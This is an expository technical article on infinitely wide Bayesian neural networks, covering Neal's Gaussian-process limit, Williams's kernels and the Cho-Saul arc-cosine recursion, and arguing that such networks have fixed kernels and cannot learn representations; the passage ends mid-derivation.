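# Why infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian priors have fixed kernels and cannot learn representations

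## Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and kernels

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which Bayes' rule updates when data arrive. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with the usual variance scaling, the network becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. This Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity between inputs. Data still change the model's predictions, but not what its hidden layers encode. Most explanations of why deep networks work, however, depend on the hidden layers learning from data.

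### Weights, priors and posteriors

A feedforward network passes an input through a stack of layers. The simplest case has one hidden layer and one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the components of the input $x$, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation function. Common choices are tanh and the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The result is the unit's activity $h_j(x)$, and the output is a weighted sum of activities:

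$$h_j(x)=\phi\Big(b_j+\sum_k w_{jk}x_k\Big),\qquad f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,h_j(x).$$

The width, $N$, is the number of hidden units. A deep network has $L$ hidden layers, each taking the activities of the layer below as input.

Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, describes the Bayesian alternative for the same network, which puts a prior distribution on the weights, such as an independent normal distribution on each. The variance of these normals matters a great deal when the layer width $N$ is large. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, use the standard scaling, in which every weight has mean zero and the weights out of a layer of width $N$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The output is then a sum of $N$ terms that each contribute variance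 of order $1/N$, so it stays of order one as the layer gets wider.

Write $w$ for all the weights and biases together, $X$ for the $P$ training inputs and $y$ for their labels (a word that here covers real-valued targets as well as classes). Bayes' rule reads

$$p(w\mid X,y)=\frac{p(y\mid X,w)\,p(w)}{p(y\mid X)}.$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(y\mid X,w)$ is the probability of the observed labels given the inputs and weights. Regression usually assumes that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so weights with larger squared error have lower likelihood. The posterior $p(w\mid X,y)$ is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

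Individual weights are rarely of interest. But anyone who draws a set of weights from the prior has also drawn a function, the one that the network computes with those weights, so a prior on weights induces a prior on functions. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), write the step for any quantity $O$ that depends on the weights:

$$p(O)=\int p(O\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw,\qquad p(O\mid X,y)=\int p(O\mid w)\,p(w\mid X,y)\,dw.$$

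$O$ can be the outputs on a list of inputs, which gives the prior and posterior over functions. It can also be the activities of a hidden layer, so a hidden layer has a prior and a posterior too, and we can ask whether they differ.

### The kernel of a hidden layer

Suppose for a moment that the hidden layer is frozen, and only the output weights $v_j$ are random, with variance $1/N$ and no output bias. The output on any input is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, which is itself Gaussian with mean zero. Its covariance between two inputs takes one line, because the cross terms between different weights vanish:

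$$\operatorname{cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_j(x)\,h_j(x')=K(x,x').$$

$K$ is the kernel of the layer, a $P\times P$ table for $P$ inputs. Each entry is the product of a unit's activities on two inputs, averaged over the units. A large entry means that the layer responds to the two inputs in a similar way. With general variances, the covariance of the outputs is $\sigma_w^2K+\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the output bias, but nothing below depends on the difference.

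Suppose a layer has two units whose activities are $(1,\,1)$ on input $x_1$ and $(1.4,\,0.2)$ on input $x_*$. The kernel entries are $K(x_1,x_1)=(1+1)/2=1$, $K(x_*,x_*)=(1.96+0.04)/2=1$ and $K(x_1,x_*)=(1.4+0.2)/2=0.8$. Rotating both activity vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives roughly $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(1.13,\,-0.85)$. The individual units now behave quite differently, but the three kernel entries are still 1, 1 and 0.8.

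Although the kernel discards information about the hidden activities, it can be treated as the layer's representation because the weights above the layer are Gaussian. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, integrates out those weights and finds that the labels, given the hidden activities, have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $K+\sigma^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The activities enter only through $K$, so two hidden layers with the same kernel assign the same probability to every possible set of labels, and no data could favour one over the other. Aitchison, Yang and Ober (2020), in *Deep kernel processes*, show that permuting or rotating the units leaves the kernel unchanged.

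The same reasoning applies inside a deep network, since each unit in the next layer also starts from a Gaussian-weighted sum of the activities below it. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021) use this in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* to rewrite the prior of a deep model as a chain of such tables, where each table depends on the layers beneath only through the table just below it. Under Gaussian weights, the kernel is all that matters for predictions, though it is too coarse to show what a particular unit detects.

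### Gaussian processes and their predictions

The frozen network is an example of a Gaussian process. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables of which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values $f(x)$, one for each possible input, so the process is a distribution over functions. If the mean is zero, the covariance $k(x,x')$ between function values fully specifies the process. Statisticians call this covariance function a kernel. A kernel need not come from a network. The chapter's running example is the squared exponential, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$, which is close to one for nearby inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart.

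Prediction requires only linear algebra. Let $K$ be the $P\times P$ table of kernel values among the training inputs and $k_*$ the list of kernel values between a test input $x_*$ and each training input. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the labels gives a Gaussian for $f(x_*)$ with

$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

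With one training point the matrices shrink to single numbers. Use the two-unit layer above, so that $k(x_1,x_1)=k(x_*,x_*)=1$ and $k(x_1,x_*)=0.8$, and set the noise variance to 0.25. Before any label arrives, $f(x_*)$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the label at $x_1$ is 2. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{0.8}{1+0.25}\times 2=1.28,\qquad \text{variance}=1-\frac{0.8^2}{1+0.25}=0.488.$$

The prediction moves most of the way towards the observed label, and the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.70. If the label had been $-2$, the mean would have been $-1.28$ and the variance would still have been 0.488. Rasmussen and Williams point out that, in general, the mean is a linear combination of the labels, while the variance depends only on the inputs.

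A Gaussian process therefore learns in the sense that labels change its predictions, but they do not change the kernel entry of 0.8. A different hidden layer might have made the two inputs more similar, with a kernel entry of 0.95, and the same label would then have given a mean of 1.52 and a variance of 0.278. A network that could learn from its training labels that $x_1$ and $x_*$ belong together would change the entry from 0.8 to 0.95. The formulas above do not allow this, because the modeller chooses $k$ beforehand.

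In what follows, a fixed kernel is one that does not depend on the labels once the modeller has set its hyperparameters. Kernels usually have a few of these free constants, such as the distance over which the squared exponential decays, or the depth and weight variance of a network. The modeller can fit them to the labels by maximising the marginal likelihood. For example, Rasmussen and Williams generate data with a decay length of 1, and the marginal likelihood is clearly higher at that value than at 0.3 or 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of tuning but regard it as far less flexible than the top layer of a deep network. This seems right, because a few constants cannot adjust $P(P+1)/2$ entries independently.

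### What happens when the hidden layer is random too

In a Bayesian neural network the hidden weights are also random, so the kernel matrix of a hidden layer, called the empirical kernel, is random. At finite width, the prior spreads probability over many possible values of this matrix.

The wide limit follows from two theorems. The law of large numbers states that the average of $N$ independent draws from one distribution converges to the mean of that distribution as $N$ grows. The empirical kernel is an average over units, so it converges to a single non-random kernel, often called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The central limit theorem states that the sum of $N$ independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance, divided by $\sqrt N$, approaches a Gaussian. Applied to the output, it makes the prior over functions a Gaussian process.

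In the infinite-width limit, the prior over the kernel is a point mass, or degenerate distribution, which puts all its probability on one value. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales, so a value with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero. The posterior over the kernel is therefore the same point mass, whatever the data. Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, give this as the reason why learning about the features disappears.

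This argument is correct for an infinite network. It is less informative about very wide finite networks, whose priors over the kernel are narrow but not point masses. In those networks, whether the data can change the kernel depends on whether the likelihood strengthens as fast as the prior tightens when $N$ grows.

### Label dependence and spread

A small example shows how labels could change a kernel. The diagonal entries are fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.25, but the entry for a pair of training inputs is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal prior probability. If the labels on the two inputs are 1 and 1, their joint Gaussian density is higher under 0.8, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of 0.8 from 50 to 61 per cent. If the labels are 1 and $-1$, the probability of 0.8 falls to 27 per cent. Matching labels therefore make the higher similarity more probable and opposite labels make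 it less probable, which is a simple form of representation learning. If all the prior probability is on 0.8 instead, the entry stays at 0.8 under either set of labels.

If the model has ten outputs instead of one, with independent output weights, and all ten have the labels 1 and 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.8 is raised to the tenth power and the posterior probability of 0.8 reaches about 99 per cent. As the number of outputs grows, the posterior approaches a point mass at 0.8, or at 0.2 if every output has the labels 1 and $-1$ instead. In this limit the posterior has no spread, but its location still depends on the labels.

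Much of the literature does not distinguish between a kernel posterior that has spread and one that depends on the labels. Loría and Bhadra describe representation learning as "learning a non-degenerate posterior of a random kernel", which requires spread. Yang and colleagues construct a wide limit that learns representations without it. They let the number of outputs grow in proportion to the width, in practice by copying the labels, so that the likelihood strengthens as fast as the prior does. Milsom and colleagues, in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023), explain that if the best-scoring set of kernels is unique, the posterior is still a point distribution, but its location now depends on the likelihood and hence on the labels. Conversely, a hidden layer with no connection to the output would keep all the spread of its prior and learn nothing.

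Whether the posterior over kernels depends on the labels is therefore a separate question from whether it has any spread. The hidden layers adapt to the task only if this posterior depends on the labels, while its spread represents uncertainty about how they should adapt. A prior with no spread is a concern mainly because an exact point-mass prior also rules out label dependence. From here on, "representation learning" means that the posterior over a network's hidden-layer kernels changes when the labels change. The standard infinite-width limit has neither label dependence nor spread, and some of the proposed remedies restore only one of them.

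## One hidden layer: Neal's limit

Around 1990, people often kept neural networks small to prevent overfitting. Radford Neal thought this made little sense for a Bayesian. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, later remarked that the function one needs is seldom a sum of three tanh functions, so a network with only a few hidden units is a poor model from the start. *Priors for Infinite Networks*, a 1994 technical report that became a chapter of Neal's revised doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996), showed that the width can go to infinity without harm if the prior on the weights is scaled properly, because the prior over functions then converges to a reasonable limit. With Gaussian priors, this limit is a Gaussian process. Neal was already uneasy about what happened to the hidden units in this limit.

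### A sum of many small terms

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output. Write each output weight as $v_j=\sigma_w\varepsilon_j/\sqrt N$, where the $\varepsilon_j$ are independent with mean zero and variance one. At a single input $x$ the output is

$$f(x)=c+\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\varepsilon_j\,h_j(x).$$

The terms $\varepsilon_jh_j(x)$ are independent because each unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, and identically distributed because every unit has the same prior. Each term has mean zero because $\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $h_j(x)$. This holds even for ReLU units, whose activities are never negative. The variance of each term is $\mathbb E[h(x)^2]$. If this is finite, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[h(x)^2]$ by the central limit theorem. Adding an independent Gaussian bias $c$ keeps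 it Gaussian.

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ is the only power of the width that keeps the hidden layer's contribution to the output finite and nonzero as $N$ grows. If the output weights had constant variance, the output variance would grow in proportion to $N$. If their standard deviation shrank like $1/N$, the hidden layer's contribution would vanish, leaving only the bias.

The individual terms can be far from Gaussian. Suppose every activity and every $\varepsilon_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with $\sigma_w=1$ and no bias. A network with four units has five possible outputs, $-2,-1,0,1,2$, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. With 100 units there are 101 possible outputs spaced 0.2 apart, and their probabilities closely follow a bell curve.

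A distribution over functions needs more than one input. Stack the outputs at $P$ inputs into a vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}f(x_1)\\ \vdots\\ f(x_P)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}c\\ \vdots\\ c\end{pmatrix}+\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\varepsilon_j\begin{pmatrix}h_j(x_1)\\ \vdots\\ h_j(x_P)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors in the sum are independent across units. The entries within one vector are not, because the same unit responds to all $P$ inputs. The multivariate central limit theorem allows for this: the sum approaches a joint Gaussian whose covariances are those of a single term. So in the limit

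$$\operatorname{cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big].$$

The expectation is over the incoming weights and bias of one hidden unit. The term $\sigma_b^2$ appears in every entry because the same output bias is added at every input. The argument works for any finite list of inputs, so the limit is by definition a Gaussian process.

*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) gives this derivation for two inputs and any number of outputs, and adds a step that Neal left out. The limiting Gaussians for different lists of inputs agree wherever the lists overlap, so the Kolmogorov extension theorem guarantees that a single distribution over functions produces them all. This is enough for predictions at finitely many points, but the result covers only a countable set of inputs, so it cannot settle questions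 such as whether the limiting functions are continuous. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) removes this limitation by proving that the whole random function converges on any closed and bounded region of inputs.

All these statements are for a fixed list of inputs as the width grows. For polynomial activations, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) bounds the total distance from the Gaussian by a constant times $\sqrt{P/N}$. This bound is informative only if the width $N$ is large compared with the number of inputs $P$.

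### Which assumptions matter

The variance of each term must be finite. A bounded activation such as tanh guarantees this, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, assumes boundedness for that reason. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the weaker condition $\mathbb E[h(x)^2]<\infty$, which ReLU units satisfy because they grow only linearly and their input is Gaussian. For networks with several hidden layers, Matthews and colleagues require $|\phi(u)|$ to stay below some straight line in $|u|$, which excludes exponential units. With a single layer, exponential units would also work, because $\mathbb E[e^{2z}]=e^{2s^2}$ is finite when $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. An activation has to be quite contrived to break the limit. Matthews and colleagues build one that turns a Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, whose tails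 are so heavy that its mean does not exist.

The output weights need zero mean and finite variance, but their distribution can otherwise have any shape, as the example with weights of $\pm1/\sqrt N$ showed. The limiting kernel depends on that distribution only through its variance. Neal also studied output weights with infinite variance, which lead to a non-Gaussian limit in which some individual units keep a visible effect. For the other parameters, the shape of the distribution matters more. Hanin points out that the output bias is a single term, so if it has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the output stays non-Gaussian at any width. For the incoming weights, each hidden unit sums over a fixed number of input components, so no central limit theorem applies and the details of their distribution affect $\mathbb E[h(x)h(x')]$.

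Of the assumptions behind the limit, practitioners most often drop independence between units. A modeller unsure of the scale of the weights may put a prior on that scale, and all the units then share one random number. Suppose $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, with no bias and $\mathbb E[h(x)^2]=1$. In the wide limit the output has variance 1, but its fourth moment is $3\times(0.25+2.25)/2=3.75$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of variance 1. Widening the network does not remove the excess, because every unit uses the same draw. Williams therefore keeps the hyperparameters fixed while integrating out the weights, then averages over the hyperparameters by simulation.

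### Freezing the hidden layer

The central limit theorem gives the distribution of the outputs directly from that of the weights, but it doesn't show why the kernel stops being random. A second derivation shows this by drawing the weights in two stages.

Draw the hidden layer first and hold it fixed. With Gaussian output weights this is the frozen network described earlier, whose outputs are exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance $\sigma_w^2\hat K+\sigma_b^2$, where $\hat K$ is the empirical kernel of the layer that was drawn. A different hidden layer would have given a different Gaussian, so the prior over functions at finite width is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible empirical kernel:

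$$p(f)=\int \mathcal N\big(f;\,0,\ \sigma_w^2\hat K+\sigma_b^2\big)\;p(\hat K)\;d\hat K.$$

As the width grows, $\hat K(x,x')$ converges to the limiting kernel, $\mathbb E[h(x)h(x')]$, by the law of large numbers, so the mixture converges to a single component, the same Gaussian process as before. Hanin bases a general proof on this argument, using the central limit theorem in place of exact normality when the output weights are not Gaussian.

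Threshold units make the convergence easy to picture. Suppose the input is a point in the plane, and each unit has activity $+1$ on one side of a random line through the origin and $-1$ on the other. The product $h_j(x)h_j(x')$ is $-1$ if the line of unit $j$ separates the two points and $+1$ otherwise, so

$$\hat K(x,x')=1-2\times(\text{fraction of units whose line separates } x \text{ and } x').$$

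If the points are 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, a random line separates them with probability 60/180, or one third. In a layer of ten units, two lines might separate them, which gives a kernel entry of 0.6, or five might, which gives 0. In a layer of a million units, the entry is typically within about 0.001 of its limit, $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. Each unit is still random, and a second draw of the network would have different units separating the points. But the output depends only on the proportion of units that separate them, which is now predictable.

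Aitchison considers linear hidden units, $h_j(x)=\sum_k w_{jk}x_k$, with $d$ input components and incoming weights of variance $1/d$. The limiting kernel is $x\cdot x'/d$, which measures the similarity of the raw inputs. With infinitely many hidden units, this two-layer network defines exactly the same distribution over functions as Bayesian linear regression directly on the inputs, without a hidden layer.

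### Williams's kernels

Neal's formula contains an unevaluated expectation. Williams regarded the theorem as an existence proof and calculated the expectation for two kinds of hidden unit.

The first has the error function as its activation, $\operatorname{erf}(z)=\tfrac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}dt$, an S-shaped curve that closely resembles tanh after rescaling. Put a 1 in front of each input to take care of the bias, so that $\tilde x=(1,x_1,\dots,x_d)$, and let $\Sigma$ be the prior covariance matrix of a unit's bias and incoming weights. Then

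$$\mathbb E[h(x)h(x')]=\frac2\pi\,\arcsin\!\left(\frac{2\,\tilde x^{\top}\Sigma\,\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\,\tilde x^{\top}\Sigma\,\tilde x)(1+2\,\tilde x'^{\top}\Sigma\,\tilde x')}}\right).$$

With a single input component and variance 1 for both its weight and the hidden bias, the fraction is $4/5$ and the kernel entry is 0.59 at $x=x'=1$. For $x=1$ and $x'=-1$, the numerator is zero, so a label at one point does not change the prediction at the other. If the hidden biases are zero instead, the two entries are 0.46 and $-0.46$. Increasing the weight variance to 100 then changes them to 0.94 and $-0.94$, because most units saturate near $+1$ or $-1$ and behave like threshold units. Williams shows that for large inputs the formula approaches $1-2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs, which agrees with the count of separating lines above.

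The squared exponential kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The error-function kernel is not, because centring the weights on zero makes it also depend on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), plot functions drawn from it and note that they should level off far from the origin in either direction, as expected from a sum of S-shaped curves.

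The other kind of unit responds most strongly to inputs near a centre $u$, with $h(x)=\exp(-|x-u|^2/2\sigma_g^2)$. If the centres have a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_u^2$ in each direction, the result is

$$\mathbb E[h(x)h(x')]=\Big(\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_u}\Big)^{d}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x|^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x'|^2}{2\sigma_m^2}\Big),$$

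where $1/\sigma_e^2=2/\sigma_g^2+1/\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_s^2=2\sigma_g^2+\sigma_g^4/\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_m^2=2\sigma_u^2+\sigma_g^2$. The middle factor is a squared exponential, and the outer two shrink it away from the origin, where there are few centres. In one dimension with $\sigma_g=\sigma_u=1$, the entry for an input paired with itself falls from 0.58 at the origin to 0.15 at $x=2$.

As the centres spread out ($\sigma_u\to\infty$), the outer factors flatten and the kernel becomes proportional to the standard squared-exponential kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/4\sigma_g^2)$. A wide network can approach this kernel but not reach it, because the leading factor goes to zero. Williams notes that the output weights would need infinite variance to compensate, and the central limit theorem would then no longer hold.

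Given a formula for the kernel, exact prediction from $P$ training examples takes time of order $P^3$, whereas a large finite network needs a long simulation to sample its weights. Williams found it somewhat paradoxical that infinite networks could be easier to compute with than finite ones. In a small experiment with one input and data drawn from the Gaussian process itself, finite networks of S-shaped units usually needed hundreds of units to predict about as well as the infinite network, although ten were enough for some draws.

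Neither formula contains a label, so the data can affect these kernels only if the modeller fits constants such as $\Sigma$ and $\sigma_g$. Neal does this with a prior called automatic relevance determination, which gives the weights out of each input component their own unknown scale. In the error-function kernel, a scale close to zero removes that component from the comparison between inputs, so the model can learn from the labels to ignore irrelevant measurements. This usefully changes what the hidden layer encodes, so these models can be less rigid in practice than a fixed kernel suggests. But with $d$ input components there are only $d$ such scales to adjust, and each affects every pair of inputs at once.

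### Smooth functions and Brownian ones

The activation function also decides, before any data arrive, how rough the functions will be. In the wide limit, the mean squared difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs is

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x+\delta)-f(x))^2\big]=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[(h(x+\delta)-h(x))^2\big].$$

With one-dimensional inputs, a threshold unit contributes to the right-hand side only if its threshold lies between $x$ and $x+\delta$, in which case its activity jumps by 2. The probability of this is roughly proportional to $\delta$, so the mean squared difference in the output is too, and the typical difference is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. A tanh unit's activity always changes by about its slope times $\delta$, so the typical difference is proportional to $\delta$. Moving two inputs a hundred times closer together therefore shrinks the typical difference a hundredfold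 for tanh units but only tenfold for threshold units.

Square-root scaling is characteristic of Brownian motion, the path of a particle under random collisions, which is continuous but too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Neal therefore calls the functions from step units locally Brownian and those from smooth units smooth. The correlation between outputs falls off with the distance between nearby inputs for step units, and with the square of that distance for smooth units. Neal also obtains intermediate functions, called fractional Brownian, in the 1996 chapter.

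The distinction is less sharp at the distances that matter in practice. A tanh unit with large incoming weights is almost a step, so a network of such units gives functions that look rough at large scales and smooth only at small ones. In Neal's sample functions from networks of 1,000 units, raising the standard deviation of the incoming weights from 1 to 5 makes the functions visibly wigglier. The right standard deviation is usually unknown, so Neal gives it a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude.

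### What Neal thought was lost

Infinite networks are therefore reasonable priors over functions, but Neal called them "in some respects disappointing". He observed that if the covariance function is available, one can make predictions by matrix operations without an actual network. His more fundamental objection concerned the hidden units.

Under standard scaling with $\sigma_w=1$, the output weights of a layer of 10,000 units have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest is only about 0.04 in size. A tanh unit has an activity of at most 1, so even the most influential unit can shift an output of order one by only about 0.04, and this shift goes to zero as the width grows. Neal concluded that such units do not represent "hidden features" that capture important aspects of the data. For example, the prior makes it vanishingly improbable that a single unit detects wheels and strongly affects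 whether the network classifies an image as a car.

That conclusion is right about individual units, but it does not by itself rule out representation learning. The kernel is an average over the whole layer, so it would change if all the units changed their responses in a coordinated way, however little each unit contributes to the output. *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues, 2024) cites work on infinitely wide networks that learn features under another scaling, called mean-field, in which each unit contributes even less.

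Neal's other observation concerned networks with several outputs. Suppose outputs $a$ and $b$ share a hidden layer, with

$$f_a(x)=c_a+\sum_j v_{aj}h_j(x),\qquad f_b(x)=c_b+\sum_j v_{bj}h_j(x).$$

Their covariance is zero at any width, because the weights $v_{aj}$ and $v_{bj}$ are independent with mean zero. At finite width the outputs are still not independent. If the hidden layer happens to be unusually active at $x$, both outputs are likely to be large in size, whatever their signs. In the two-stage picture this dependence has a simple formula:

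$$\operatorname{cov}\big(f_a(x)^2,\,f_b(x)^2\big)=\sigma_w^4\,\operatorname{var}\big(\hat K(x,x)\big).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as the empirical kernel converges. In the limit the outputs are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, so they are independent. Neal's thesis attributed this independence to the independence of the output weights alone. Hanin corrects this, since independent output weights are not enough to make the outputs independent at finite width.

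An infinite network with ten outputs is therefore equivalent to ten separate networks with one output each. Suppose one output has ten thousand labels and a closely related one has ten. In a finite network, the ten thousand labels could shape hidden units that the second output also uses. In the infinite network, with fixed hyperparameters and independent noise on each output, the second output's predictions depend only on its own ten labels. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes the prior's fixed assumption that the outputs are unrelated as "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs", since no amount of data can change it.

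The outputs can be dependent in two cases, though the kernel is fixed in both. If the modeller gives the output weights of each hidden unit a correlated prior, the outputs are also correlated in the limit, but by an amount chosen in advance rather than learned. In classification with a softmax, each class probability depends on all the outputs, so the likelihood can make the outputs dependent in the posterior even if they were independent in the prior.

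Finite networks do develop the missing connections between outputs. Baglioni and colleagues sampled the posterior of one-hidden-layer networks trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and measured the overlap between the weight vectors of different outputs. With 1,000 hidden units, the outputs for cars, ships and trucks had clearly negative overlaps, averaging about $-0.1$ per hidden unit. They give the plausible explanation that if the hidden layer represents vehicles in similar ways, the output weights must diverge to distinguish them. With 10,000 hidden units, the overlaps were very small, as Neal's limit predicts.

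These connections did little to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and another image dataset, Baglioni and colleagues compared carefully tuned finite networks, trained with the Adam optimiser, with the best infinite-width predictor and found roughly equal accuracy. They call this "somewhat disappointing" for the kind of feature learning in such networks. However, they tested only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and the strongest claims for learned representations concern deeper networks.

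## Many layers: the Cho and Saul recursion

Neal's theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer. In a deep network every hidden layer has its own kernel, and in the wide limit a short formula computes each kernel from the kernel of the layer below. Cho and Saul derived this formula for ReLU and related units in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). They wanted better kernels for support vector machines and proved nothing about deep Bayesian networks. Theorems connecting the formula to those networks came almost a decade later.

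### The arc-cosine kernels

Cho and Saul started with one infinitely wide layer whose units have the activation $\Theta(z)z^n$, where $\Theta(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. Degree $n=0$ gives a step unit, $n=1$ a ReLU, and $n=2$ a unit that squares its positive inputs. They gave each weight an independent standard normal distribution and defined the kernel of degree $n$ as twice the expected product of a unit's activities on two inputs with $d$ components:

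$$k_n(x,x')=2\int \frac{e^{-|w|^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\;\Theta(w\cdot x)\,\Theta(w\cdot x')\,(w\cdot x)^n(w\cdot x')^n\,dw.$$

The integral runs over all $d$ weights, but its value depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle $\theta$ between them. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so we can rotate the axes until $x$ lies along the first axis and $x'$ lies in the plane of the first two. The other $d-2$ weights then have no effect on the unit's response to either input. Within this plane, a unit is active on both inputs only if its weight vector is less than 90 degrees from each of them. These directions form a wedge of $\pi-\theta$ radians out of the full $2\pi$.

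For step units the kernel is just twice the probability of landing in the wedge, $1-\theta/\pi$. For ReLU units it also matters where in the wedge the weight vector lies. If the vector has length $r$ in the plane and makes an angle $\alpha$ with $x$, the product of the two activities is $|x||x'|\,r^2\cos\alpha\cos(\alpha-\theta)$. The average of $r^2$ is 2, so

$$k_1(x,x')=\frac{2\,|x||x'|}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha=\frac{|x||x'|}{\pi}\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

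Cho and Saul give a general result for every degree:

$$k_n(x,x')=\frac1\pi\,|x|^n|x'|^n\,J_n(\theta),\qquad J_0(\theta)=\pi-\theta,\qquad J_1(\theta)=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta.$$

Cho and Saul call these arc-cosine kernels, because $\theta$ is the arc cosine of $x\cdot x'/|x||x'|$. The step kernel discards the lengths of the inputs, since $k_0(x,x)=1$ for every $x$. The ReLU kernel keeps them, with $k_1(x,x)=|x|^2$. It also gives $k_1(x,-x)=0$, because without a bias no ReLU unit is active on both an input and its negative. The degree-2 kernel has $k_2(x,x)=3|x|^4$, so doubling an input's length multiplies this entry by 16.

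The step kernel is also rough. The squared distance between the feature vectors of two inputs is $2-2k_0=2\theta/\pi$, which shrinks in proportion to $\theta$ rather than $\theta^2$ as the inputs approach each other. The same roughness makes Neal's functions from step units locally Brownian. A later report, *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, describes the kernels as curved surfaces with a metric and a volume element, but finds that the step kernel, the simplest in the family, has no such description, probably because of this roughness.

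### From one layer to the next

Now take a deep network with very wide hidden layers, and suppose that the kernel of layer $\ell-1$ has already converged to a fixed table $K^{(\ell-1)}$. Each unit in layer $\ell$ adds its bias to a Gaussian-weighted sum of the activities below. Call the result $z$, the unit's pre-activation. Its values at two inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

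$$\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x').$$

The unit then applies the activation function $\phi$. The kernel of layer $\ell$ is the average of $\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))$ over its units, and as the layer widens this average converges to an expectation:

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],\qquad (z,z')\ \text{Gaussian with covariance}\ \Sigma^{(\ell)}.$$

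The recursion starts with the kernel of the inputs, $K^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$. To compute each layer's kernel at $(x,x')$, we need only three values of the previous layer's kernel, those at $(x,x')$, $(x,x)$ and $(x',x')$.

For ReLU units, the wedge integral supplies the expectation. Any two Gaussian variables with mean zero have the same joint distribution as $w\cdot u$ and $w\cdot u'$, where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $u$ and $u'$ are two vectors in a plane with suitable lengths and a suitable angle. The calculation for raw inputs therefore applies again at every layer, with $u$ and $u'$ in place of $x$ and $x'$. Lee and colleagues write the result with both variances included:

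$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x',x')}\;J_1\big(\theta^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad \cos\theta^{(\ell)}=\frac{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')}{\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x',x')}}.$$

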